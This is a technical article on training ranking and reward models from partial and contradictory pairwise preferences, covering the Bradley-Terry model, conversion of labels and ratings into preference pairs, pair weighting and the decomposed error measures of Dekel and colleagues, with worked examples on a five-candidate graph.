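# Learning a ranking model from partial and conflicting pairwise preferences

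## What the data look like and what the model must learn

Learning to rank from pairwise preferences means training a model to order candidates from best to worst, using only statements that one candidate is better than another. The task comes up in web search, in sorting news articles into categories, and in training language models to give answers that people prefer. The data usually lack comparisons for some pairs and often contain contradictions, but the model must still return a complete order.

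Each training example has an *input* x, such as a search query, a news article or a prompt to a language model. The *candidates* y are the things to rank for that input, such as web pages, subject categories or possible responses. A *preference pair* marks one candidate as better than another for that input. The example's *preference graph* has an arrow for each preference pair, from the better candidate to the worse. *Log-Linear Models for Label Ranking* (Dekel, Manning and Singer, 2003) requires only that a graph have at most one arrow between any two candidates and none from a candidate to itself.

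Preferences are *partial* when they leave some pairs of candidates uncompared, as they nearly always do. Dekel and colleagues tested their method on about 66,000 Reuters articles with 103 possible categories, which makes 5,253 pairs of categories per article. For a language model, a prompt has practically endless possible responses, but each entry in the usual dataset, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, has one preferred and one rejected response.

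A pair may have no recorded preference even though someone looked at it. In the robot and video-game experiments of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched two short clips and could pick one, call them equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded a tie as half a preference in each direction and discarded the incomparable pairs.

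From these data, the model learns a *score function* f(x, y), which takes an input and a candidate and returns one number, also called a utility or, for language models, a reward. Sorting the candidates by score gives the ranking. The ranking is complete because, of any two different scores, one is larger. It has no cycles because if candidate 1 scores above 2 and 2 scores above 3, then 1 scores above 3. Only equal scores need an extra rule, and *Constraint Classification for Multiclass Classification and Ranking* (Har-Peled, Roth and Zimak, 2002) puts the lower-numbered candidate first.

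A model trained on sparse, contradictory preferences produces a ranking that looks as orderly as the ranking from a model trained on perfect ones. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that a reward function can represent preferences if they cover every pair and are transitive (A over B and B over C imply A over C). Real preference data often meet neither condition.

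### A graph with five candidates

Dekel and colleagues illustrated their method with a graph that is both partial and contradictory. It has five candidates, numbered 1 to 5, and eight arrows: 1→2, 1→4, 1→5, 2→3, 3→1, 3→5, 5→2 and 5→4.

| Candidate | Beats | Loses to | No comparison with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 5 | 3 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | – | 1, 5 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 | – |

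Five candidates make ten pairs, so two pairs are missing, 2 with 4 and 3 with 4. The other comparisons give indirect evidence about both. Candidate 3 beats 1 and 5, and each of those beats 4, so it seems fairly safe to put 3 above 4. The case for putting 2 above 4 is weaker, because every chain of arrows from 2 to 4 starts with 2→3, candidate 2's only win.

The graph contains three cycles, 1→2→3→1, 2→3→5→2, and 1→5→2→3→1, all of which include the arrow 2→3. No scores can satisfy a cycle. In the first, candidate 1 would have to score above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1, so candidate 1 would have to score above itself. Any score function, however large the model, must therefore contradict at least one of the eight arrows.

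Suppose a model gives candidates 1 to 5 the scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Sorting by score gives the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. This order contradicts the preferences 3→1, 5→2 and 5→4. It also ranks the two pairs with no recorded preference, placing 2 and 3 above 4.

### Three sources of conflict

Unreliable answers alone can cause a cycle within one example, like those in the graph. In *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences*, Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues assume that each input has a true ranking, but that observation errors can make preferences conflict.

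Such errors are probably common. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of language-model responses and then compared them again three days later. They chose the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had first called one slightly better.

This much inconsistency could produce cycles even when a person's real preferences are consistent. If each person has a fixed order in mind and gets any single answer wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then two answers to the same question agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). Agreement of 68% implies p = 0.2. If such a person compares all three pairs among three candidates, the answers form a cycle with probability p(1 − p), which is 16%, or about one triple in six. The 16% is only a rough guide because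 the sample is small, some people may have changed their minds, and the split between "much" and "slightly" suggests that errors are concentrated on close calls.

Preferences can also conflict without anyone having made a mistake, because people want different things. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, notes that people differ on writing style, tone, level of detail and how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, even when a question has a correct answer.

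Pooling their answers can produce a cycle even when no one's own preferences contain one. Suppose Ann ranks three candidates 1, 2, 3, Ben ranks them 2, 3, 1, and Cleo ranks them 3, 1, 2. Ann and Cleo put 1 above 2, Ann and Ben put 2 above 3, and Ben and Cleo put 3 above 1. The majority preferences are therefore 1→2→3→1, the same cycle as in the five-candidate graph. This is the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) applies it to language models and shows that, when no pair splits evenly, a reward model that ranks every pair as the majority does exists if and only if the majority preferences form no cycle.

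Finally, the model may be too limited to fit all the examples together, even if each example is free of cycles and the people all agree. For example, if the input is a single number and each candidate's score is a straight line in that number, two candidates' lines cross at most once. If people prefer candidate 1 when the input is 1, candidate 2 when it is 2, and candidate 1 again when it is 3, no pair of lines fits all three examples, although a pair of curves could. Har-Peled and colleagues guarantee that constraint classification, their method for fitting linear scores to preference pairs, can find a model that satisfies every pair, but only if such a model exists.

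In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained language models as reward models, using comparisons about helpfulness and comparisons about harmlessness, which conflict. A model trained on only one kind did significantly worse than chance on the other. When they trained on both kinds, raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They tentatively suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so can apply a different standard to each.

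More model capacity can resolve this kind of conflict, but not a cycle within one example. It helps with disagreement between people only if the input includes information about who is judging.

### From scores to probabilities

Since scores cannot satisfy every arrow in a cyclic graph, a common approach is to ask for less and treat each preference as the outcome of a chancy process. The *Bradley-Terry model* is the standard way to do this. It turns two scores into the probability that one candidate beats the other:

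$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x,y)}}{e^{f(x,y)} + e^{f(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equivalently, the log-odds that y beats y′ equal the difference of their scores. In the scores above, candidate 1 has a 2 and candidate 2 has a 1, so the difference is 1 and the probability that candidate 1 beats candidate 2 is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

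Zeng and colleagues describe one way to derive the Bradley-Terry formula. Each time a person compares two candidates, they perceive each one's value as its score plus random noise, and they choose whichever seems higher. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly.

To fit the scores, one minimises the *log loss*, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each preference in the data. Writing y⁺ for the better candidate in a pair and y⁻ for the worse:

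$$L(f) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(f(x,y^+) - f(x,y^-)\big)$$

The arrow 1→2, with its probability of 0.73, contributes 0.31 to the loss (using natural logarithms). The arrow 3→1 goes against the scores, so its probability is only 0.12 and it contributes 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

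Both formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to all five scores changes nothing. The amount added can even vary from one input to the next. A response that scores 2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another, and comparisons within prompts can't show which is better. Because adding a constant has no effect on the comparisons, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to have a mean of zero. Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged but raises the probability that 1 beats 2 from 0.73 to 0.88.

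The formula also limits how well the model can fit a cycle. The three score differences around 1→2→3→1 always add up to zero, so raising the probability of one arrow above one half pushes at least one other below it. If these three arrows were the only data, three equal scores would fit best, with a loss of 0.69 per arrow and 2.08 in total. The scores 2, 1 and 0 satisfy two of the three arrows but have a higher total loss of 2.75, so minimising the log loss does not always satisfy as many preferences as possible.

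The Bradley-Terry model makes an assumption about how people choose that can be wrong. As the gap in scores grows, its predicted probability that the lower-scored option wins shrinks towards zero, whereas real people misclick and lose concentration at some steady rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that an answer was random. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when the data do not follow the model, minimising the log loss yields the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of distance between distributions), with frequently compared pairs counting for more.

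### A short history

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to the late 1920s, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a closely related model of comparative judgment and Ernst Zermelo wrote down the Bradley-Terry formula to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and in 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice. In its basic form, the model gives each item, such as a chess player, a wine or a scientific journal, one fixed strength.

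In label ranking, which Har-Peled and colleagues (2002) and Dekel and colleagues (2003) helped to establish, the scores depend on the input. The label "government borrowing" should rank high for one news article and low for the next, whereas a wine has one strength for everybody. Both methods accept partial preferences for each example, and Dekel and colleagues also explicitly allow cycles.

Modern reward models date from the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues. They used a neural network as the score function, trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on people's choices between clips one or two seconds long, and used the scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. Contractors typically needed three to five seconds per comparison, and half an hour to five hours of their time was enough to learn most of the tasks.

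Researchers next applied preference learning to language models. In the basic recipe that Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model by sampling responses and scoring them with the reward model. This recipe attracted most of the attention in the field in early 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, but preferences remain important for qualities that are hard to check, such as style. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bradley-Terry is still the most common basis for reward models, and *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports its use in a production chat system.

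Gaps and contradictions matter more in this setting than in a search engine, where the scores only sort a fixed list. Here the scores are used to train a language model, which keeps producing new responses that nobody has compared with anything. The reward model still gives each one a definite score. Where the people who supplied the data disagreed, the fitted scores amount to a compromise that nobody chose deliberately, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly under it.

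## Turning labels, ratings and rankings into preference pairs

Developers have to derive most preference pairs from other kinds of data, such as the category an editor gave an article or a mark out of ten. The table lists the usual conversion rules for an input with k candidates.

| What the data record | Preference pairs | Number of pairs | With five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct label | The correct label over each other label | k − 1 | 4 |
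| Several correct labels, l in all | Each correct label over each incorrect one | l(k − l) | 6, if two are correct |
| Grades or levels | Each candidate over all those at lower levels | For every two levels, multiply their sizes; then add up | 8, for levels of 1, 2 and 2 |
| Numerical ratings | The higher-rated candidate over the lower-rated | k(k − 1)/2, minus the ties | 10, without ties |
| A full ranking | Each candidate over all those below it | k(k − 1)/2 | 10 |
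| One click or purchase | The chosen candidate over the others on show | k − 1 | 4 |
| Pass or fail, with p passes | Each pass over each failure | p(k − p) | 6, if two pass |

Dekel and colleagues use these rules for labels, as do Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier in *Pairwise Preference Learning and Ranking* (2003). A single correct label gives no information about the order of the other labels. When there are several correct labels, the conversion treats every label the editor left off as wrong, including any the editor forgot.

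For a full ranking of k candidates, Har-Peled and colleagues need only the k − 1 pairs of neighbours, because scores that satisfy those pairs satisfy all the others too. This is safe when a model can satisfy every pair, but otherwise the choice of pairs affects how heavily a mistake counts. If the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model moves candidate 1 to the bottom, it breaks one of the four neighbouring pairs but four of all ten pairs.

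Levels can come from the way categories are organised rather than from the person who labelled the example. The Reuters categories form a tree, in which "government borrowing" is a kind of "government finance". Dekel and colleagues put an article's correct categories in a top layer, their siblings in the tree in a second layer and everything else in a third, with arrows from each layer to all lower ones. The resulting graph ranks "government revenue" above "sports" for an article on government borrowing. This preference is sensible, but it comes from the design of the tree, and no reader of the article expressed it.

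### Missing pairs, clicks and test results

Entering a missing pair as a tie would change the scores, so it is not equivalent to leaving the pair out. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier train a separate model for each pair of labels and skip any example with no known preference between the two. In the five-candidate graph, nobody compared 2 with 4. Under the scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, leaving the pair out adds nothing to the log loss, while entering it as half a preference in each direction adds 1.13. This falls to its minimum of 0.69 only if candidates 2 and 4 have equal scores, so the tie would pull their scores together even though the indirect evidence, which is weak, puts them in a definite order.

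Clicks carry a different risk, since the person may never have looked at the candidates they didn't click. *Adapting Ranking SVM to Document Retrieval* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2006) points out that search users mostly click on results near the top. If someone clicks the fourth of ten results, the rule in the table gives nine pairs, six of them against results further down the page. Pairing the click only with the three results above it is safer, but then every pair puts a lower result over a higher one, which makes the existing ranking look worse than it is. A purchase probably reflects more thought than a click, but the buyer may not have seen the alternatives either.

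The process that picks the pairs can depend on the ranking itself. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) models this by assuming that a full ranking exists but the data reveal only the candidates at two of its positions. Each pair of positions has some probability of being the one revealed. An analyst who ignores these probabilities can get biased estimates, even if every recorded pair is correct.

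Pass/fail verdicts look cleaner, especially when a program produces them. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which trains reward models that reason before they judge, makes a pair from a question only if it has both a correct and an incorrect response. Questions that the language model always gets right or always gets wrong therefore produce no pairs.

The developer must also decide what counts as a pass. In *CodeScaler* (2026), a reward model for computer code, a solution passes only if it succeeds on every test. The researchers also trained a version that accepted solutions passing more than 70% of tests, and it did worse both as a reward for reinforcement learning and at picking the best of several solutions. They attribute this to incomplete tests, since a solution that passes nearly all of them may still have errors that the tests miss. The strict rule still loses information, because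 a solution that passes 90% of tests and one that passes none both count as failures and so don't form a pair.

### What ratings lose and gain

Ratings of 9, 8 and 3 produce the same three pairs as ratings of 6, 5 and 4, because pairs keep the order of the ratings but discard the sizes of the gaps. Equal ratings usually produce no pair. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains reward models for robots on images, leaves out these ties to avoid forcing the two candidates to have equal scores.

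Converting ratings into preference pairs removes some differences between raters. If a harsh rater gives two responses 5 and 3, and a generous rater gives them 9 and 7, both sets of ratings produce the same pair. This works only when the same person rated both responses. If the harsh rater gives the better response a 5 and the generous rater gives the worse one a 7, the conversion produces a false preference that can't be distinguished from a correct one by looking at the pair.

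Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse when pairing helps. They assume that a rating r of response y to prompt x has three parts:

$$r = f^*(x,y) + b^*(x) + \text{noise}$$

The model can learn f\*. The offset b\* is arbitrary, but all responses to the prompt share it, so subtracting one response's rating from another's cancels it. A model can be trained by fitting scores directly to ratings or by fitting score differences to rating differences, a form of pairing that keeps the gap sizes. If the model chooses from a finite set of functions, the error bound for direct fitting includes a penalty for any offset the functions can't represent, and the bound for differences does not. For linear functions, neither method is always better. Taking differences removes the bias from the offset but can make the estimates more variable, so direct fitting can be better when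 the offset causes little bias.

Experimental results are just as mixed. Lee and colleagues cite work in which pairing improved mathematical reasoning and judgments of speech quality, but in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, neither approach consistently led to better play.

Some datasets record how much better people judged one response to be than another, and developers have tried several ways to keep that information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes to the Bradley-Terry loss. Here d is the preferred response's score minus the other's.

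| Method | Loss for one pair | Example settings, strongest preference first |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaling | −m log σ(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

Only the soft label sets a target for the gap. Its loss is lowest when d equals log(p/(1 − p)), which is about 2.9 for the strongest preference and 0.6 for the weakest. Under the margin and scaling losses, the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap grows, and the strength of the preference affects only the size of the gradient.

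Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all these numbers by hand, with no theory of how people choose between "better" and "slightly better". Their method divides the possible score differences into intervals, one for each answer a person can give, and learns the boundaries from the data. The middle interval stands for "about equal". If its boundaries are at −0.5 and 0.5, a pair of responses with equal scores has a 24% chance of being rated "about equal", and a pair whose scores differ by 2 has an 11% chance. The method matched or beat the hand-tuned losses on several benchmarks and predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85% of the time.

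### When single labels contradict one another

Suppose 100 training examples have identical inputs, and annotators labelled 60 of them A, 30 of them B and 10 of them C. Each example yields two pairs. An A label gives A over B and A over C, a B label gives B over A and B over C, and a C label gives C over A and C over B. No single example contains a conflict, but the examples contradict one another:

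| Comparison | For | Against | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 30 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 30 | 10 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| A over C | 60 | 10 | 6 to 1 | 1.79 |

Even the best order, A, B, C, contradicts 50 of the 200 pairs. The Bradley-Terry model can still reproduce the probabilities of all three comparisons exactly if each score is the logarithm of the class probability. A then scores log 0.6 = −0.51, B scores log 0.3 = −1.20 and C scores log 0.1 = −2.30. The differences are 0.69 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and 1.79 for A over C, which match the log-odds in the table.

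The preference odds derived from single labels are always consistent, whatever the counts. The odds of A over C are the count for A divided by the count for C, which equals the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. The majority preferences can't form a cycle, because a cycle would need A to have more labels than B, B more than C, and C more than A.

Clémençon and Vogel (2020), in *A Multiclass Classification Approach to Label Ranking*, interpret each label as the top of a hidden ranking of all the classes. The first class in the ranking is drawn according to the class probabilities, and each later class is drawn from those remaining, in proportion to their probabilities. This is the *Plackett-Luce model*, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. In such a ranking, A comes above B with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or two thirds, which gives the same 2 to 1 odds as before. Ordinary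 softmax classification fits this model to only the top place of each ranking, as *Probabilistic Zero-shot Classification with Semantic Rankings* (2015) notes.

The conflict is harmless here because the goal is to rank labels by how likely each is to be correct, which is what the derived odds measure. The same arithmetic can mislead if the candidates are responses and the labels are people's favourites. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers to long ones, and the candidates are two almost identical short answers and one long one. The short answers get 30% of the votes each and the long one gets 40%. The derived pairs favour the long answer over either short one by 4 to 3, although each short answer would beat it by 3 to 2 if people compared the two directly. Bradley-Terry fits the derived pairs exactly even though nobody made those comparisons, so the problem can't be detected from the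 quality of the fit.

Direct comparisons don't have this built-in consistency, because the odds for each pair come from separate answers. For example, the majority preferences of Ann, Ben and Cleo form a cycle, with odds of 2 to 1 on each arrow. If each of them names only a favourite, candidates 1, 2 and 3 get one vote each, and the odds for every derived pair are even. The cycle disappears from the data, although the three people disagree as much as before.

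Pairs derived from several winners behave differently from pairs derived from one. Suppose people's rankings of A, B and C follow the Plackett-Luce model with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each person marks their top two as "good" without ordering them. The rule for several correct labels puts both above the third. Since C comes last in 70.7% of rankings, B in 21.7% and A in 7.6%, the derived odds are 2.8 to 1 for A over B, 3.3 to 1 for B over C and 9.3 to 1 for A over C. These odds are again consistent with one another and give the right order, but the true odds are 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 6 to 1. The fitted scores therefore exaggerate every gap, and more data will not correct this.

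### Many pairs from one judgment

Statisticians call the conversion of rankings into pairs *rank breaking*. According to *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017), treating the pairs as independent gives about the same accuracy as fitting a model of the whole ranking when the rankings are full, but it can give inconsistent estimates when they are partial, as in the top-two example.

One remedy is to use only some of the pairs. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) describes a method that groups the safe pairs from each partial ranking into graphs. The estimates are consistent if all pairs in the same graph have equal weight. However, many recorded preferences go unused, and *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) reports a significant loss of accuracy as a result.

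Even with full rankings, the number of pairs overstates the amount of evidence. A ranking of five candidates gives ten pairs, but if a tired annotator puts the best candidate last, four of them are wrong. The ten pairs also can't form a cycle, because they come from a single order, so their consistency doesn't show that the annotator was reliable. When Har-Peled and colleagues tried to predict performance on new data, they could not apply standard bounds directly to the pairs, because those bounds assume independent examples. The dependence between pairs is also a reason to keep those from one ranking in the same training batch.

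Dependence can remain even if each judgment supplies only one pair. To train reward models, developers often sample N responses, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes what Bradley-Terry fitting recovers from such data. In a simpler case, where the rejected response is drawn independently, the fitted score is the logarithm of the ratio of how often a response is chosen to how often it is rejected, plus a constant for the prompt.

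For example, if a language model produces four responses equally often and N is 2, the worst response is the best of its pair in 1/16 of draws, and the others, in increasing order of quality, in 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. Each is the rejected response a quarter of the time, so the fitted scores are −1.39, −0.29, 0.22 and 0.56. These scores put the responses in the right order, but they would be the same whether the top response was much better than the rest or only slightly better, because they depend only on the order and on how often the language model produces each response.

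In practice, both responses come from the same set of N, so with a perfect judge the worse one never wins. The Bradley-Terry model no longer fits exactly, because no finite gap in scores gives a probability of one, and without a limit on the scores the gaps would grow forever. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with such a limit, the fitted gaps approach those of the independent case as N grows.

### Winners alone or full rankings

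Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier used simulated data to test how much it matters if people name only their favourite. The data came from an agent that ranked 20 actions by expected utility, with 1,000 training examples. A model trained on all 190 pairs per example got the top action wrong 24.0% of the time, compared with 26.4% for a model trained on only the 19 pairs that involved the top action. The gap was far larger for the ranking as a whole. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.97 with all pairs and 0.70 with only the top action's pairs. When they removed pairs at random, performance stayed reasonable with about half of them gone, but cutting the number to about a tenth made the rankings much worse.

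Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, work out how many observations each kind of feedback requires. As in the noisy-perception account of Bradley-Terry, each judgment adds fresh, independent noise to every candidate's fixed utility uᵢ:

$$U_i = u_i + N_i$$

The noise has the same distribution for every candidate, with a variance of at most V. The distribution must be log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards, as with the normal, logistic and Gumbel distributions. *Full-ranking feedback* gives the order of all the perceived utilities, and *winner-only feedback* gives only the candidate with the highest perceived utility.

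The goal is a ranking that is *ε-accurate*: if it puts two candidates in the wrong order, their true utilities must differ by less than ε. Near-ties may come out either way, but every larger gap must come out right, including gaps near the bottom. The algorithm has to achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of observations it needs is of the order of

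$$\frac{V}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{for full rankings,} \qquad \frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{for winners only,}$$

where P_min is the probability that the least successful candidate wins. Alovisetti and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves each rate and prove that no algorithm can beat it in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

A rough calculation explains both formulas. When each observation is a full ranking, it compares every pair. If two utilities differ by a small ε, the better candidate ranks higher more than half the time, by a margin on the order of ε/√V. The sampling error after n observations is about 1/√n, which falls below that margin once n exceeds V/ε².

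With winner-only feedback, the algorithm must instead compare how often the two candidates win. If each wins with probability close to P, their winning probabilities differ by about Pε/√V, while the sampling error is about √(P/n), so telling them apart takes about V/(Pε²) observations. Two candidates that each win once in a thousand times rarely appear in winner-only data, whereas every full ranking puts them in order.

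For example, if V is 1 and ε is 0.1, V/ε² is 100. With 100 candidates, P_min can't exceed 0.01, so the figure for winners is at least 10,000, and it rises quickly if some candidates are weak. Under standard Gumbel noise, which gives the Bradley-Terry model, a candidate whose utility is 7 below the best wins less than one time in a thousand.

The penalty depends on counting mistakes at the bottom of the ranking. Saha and Gopalan had earlier reported a rate for winner-only feedback that did not depend on P_min. They measured errors by the gap in eᵘ, which is proportional to the winning probability under Plackett-Luce, so swapping two candidates that rarely win counts as a small error. This measure is reasonable for a search engine that shows only its best results, but it suits a reward model less well, because a language model early in training may produce mostly poor responses, and the reward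 must still distinguish the better ones. The theory also assumes one fixed set of candidates, while a score function that takes inputs can learn about a rare winner on one input from similar candidates on another. The bounds are therefore more useful for identifying where winner-only data are weak than for estimating how many labels a project needs.

### How much each example should count

The conversion rules also determine, often unintentionally, how much influence each example has. If every pair counts equally, a ranking of nine responses, with 36 pairs, has six times the weight of a ranking of four, with 6 pairs. In search, a query with 10 relevant documents among 100 yields 900 pairs, while a query with one relevant document among 100 yields 99.

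Cao and colleagues saw the effect in Ranking SVM, a method that fits linear scores to pairs. When they trained it on two queries together, the resulting model was close to the model for the query with more relevant documents. They corrected this by multiplying the loss on each pair by the largest number of pairs for any query, divided by the number for the pair's own query. In the example above, each pair from the smaller query would get a weight of 900/99, or about 9, and the two queries would count equally. Their revised method beat the original on two datasets, but it also put more weight on errors near the top of the ranking, so equalising the queries may not explain all of the gain.

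Others make the correction as part of the averaging. Dekel and colleagues cut each example's graph into parts and divide the example's error by the number of parts, and Lee and colleagues average the loss over each prompt's pairs.

Equal weight per example has a drawback too, since a careful ranking of nine responses contains more information than a single comparison. In *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) compromise by giving each pair from a ranking of k items a weight of 1/(k − 1). The ranking of nine then has a total weight of 4.5 and the ranking of four a total of 2, a ratio of 2.25 instead of 6. They want to estimate one fixed set of strengths from all the rankings, so it makes sense for longer rankings to count for more. A search engine, however, has to serve every query, including those with only one relevant document, which is a good reason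 to give each query the same weight.

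## Choosing which ranking errors to count

Developers also have to choose what counts as an error within a single example. In the five-candidate graph, the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 contradicts three of the eight arrows (3→1, 5→2 and 5→4). This can be counted as three errors out of eight arrows, as two errors out of the four candidates that beat at least one other, since 3 and 5 are each ranked below a candidate they beat, or as one error for the whole example. The choice can change which of two models scores better, and it affects training because each way of counting leads to a different loss.

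Dekel and colleagues fit all these counts into one framework. The developer picks a *decomposition*, a rule that cuts each preference graph into parts, each of which is a smaller preference graph. A part is wrong if the scores contradict at least one of its arrows. The *generalised error* on an example is the share of its parts that are wrong:

$$\varepsilon(f;\, x, G) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s} \delta(f, G_k)$$

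Here G₁ to G_s are the parts, and δ is 1 for a wrong part and 0 for a right one. The error on a dataset is the sum of the errors on its examples, so an example with 800 arrows counts no more than an example with one.

A preference between two candidates counts as contradicted if the model gives them equal scores, so a model can't avoid errors by giving every candidate the same score. Pairs with no recorded preference don't affect the error. Cycles of preferences don't have to be removed first. They keep the error above zero, but some orders can still have a lower error than others.

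### Four ways to cut up a graph

Dekel and colleagues define four errors. The table applies them to the five-candidate graph, for the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

| Error | What makes up a part | Wrong parts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | The whole graph | The only part | 1 |
| Disagreement | A single arrow | 3→1, 5→2 and 5→4 | 3/8 |
| Domination | A candidate and everything it beats | Those of candidates 3 and 5 | 2/4 |
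| Dominated | A candidate and everything that beats it | Those of candidates 1, 2 and 4 | 3/5 |

The domination error has four parts because candidate 4 beats no other candidate. The parts for candidates 1 and 2 are right because 1 ranks above 2, 4 and 5, and 2 ranks above 3. The part for candidate 3 is wrong because 3 ranks above 5 but below 1. Candidate 5 ranks below both candidates it beats, but the two contradicted arrows count as only one wrong part.

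The dominated error covers all five candidates, since each loses at least once. Candidate 1 ranks above candidate 3, which beats it, and candidates 2 and 4 rank above candidate 5, which beats them both. Candidates 3 and 5 rank below every candidate that beats them.

The zero-one error is the crudest of the four because it treats one contradicted arrow the same as eight. If a graph contains a cycle, its zero-one error is 1 under every order, so that graph gives no reason to prefer one order over another.

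The errors can disagree about which of two orders is better. Suppose that labels 1 and 2 are correct for an article and labels 3, 4 and 5 are not, which makes six arrows. One model puts a single wrong label at the top, and another puts a single correct label at the bottom:

| Order | Zero-one | Disagreement | Domination | Dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1 | 2/6 | 2/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5, 2 | 1 | 3/6 | 1/2 | 3/3 |

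With labels like these, the domination error is the share of correct labels ranked below at least one wrong label, and the dominated error is the share of wrong labels ranked above at least one correct label. If the only mistake is one wrong label ranked above both correct ones, the domination error is 1 and the dominated error is 1/3. If the only mistake is one correct label ranked below all three wrong ones, the domination error is 1/2 and the dominated error is 1.

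Several standard measures are special cases of these errors. If an example has one correct label, the domination error has only one part and equals the ordinary zero-one classification error. The disagreement and dominated errors both equal the share of wrong labels that rank above the correct one. If the example has a full ranking and the model produces no ties, the disagreement error is the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. Kendall's tau, a common measure of the correlation between two rankings, is then 1 minus twice this error.

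### A smooth substitute for the count

It is hard to minimise any of these errors directly. A small change in the scores usually leaves the count of wrong parts unchanged, so the gradient gives no direction for improvement. Dekel and colleagues also point out that the task includes standard classification problems that are NP-complete, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. They minimise a surrogate loss instead. For a part with the set of arrows E, it is

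$$\ell(f, E) = \log_2\Big(1 + \sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)\,\in\, E} e^{\,f(x,y^-) - f(x,y^+)}\Big)$$

Each arrow contributes an exponential term whose exponent is the worse candidate's score minus the better one's. If the scores satisfy the arrow, the exponent is negative and the term lies between 0 and 1; otherwise, the exponent is zero or positive and the term is at least 1.

A wrong part has at least one contradicted arrow, so its sum is at least 1 and its loss is at least log₂ 2, which is 1. A right part has a positive sum, so its loss is above 0. In both cases the loss is at least δ. Averaging the losses over each example's parts and then adding up the examples therefore gives an upper bound on the generalised error for any decomposition.

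The loss is convex in the scores. If the scores are linear in the model's parameters, as they were for Dekel and colleagues, every local minimum of the loss is also a global one. Modern reward models are neural networks, whose scores are not linear in their parameters, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them, but the upper bound still holds.

With scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 for candidates 1 to 5, the arrows 3→1, 5→2 and 5→4 contribute terms of 7.39, 20.09 and 2.72. The other five terms add up to 0.94.

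| Decomposition | Error | Surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1.00 | 5.01 |
| Disagreement | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| Domination | 0.50 | 2.16 |
| Dominated | 0.60 | 2.01 |

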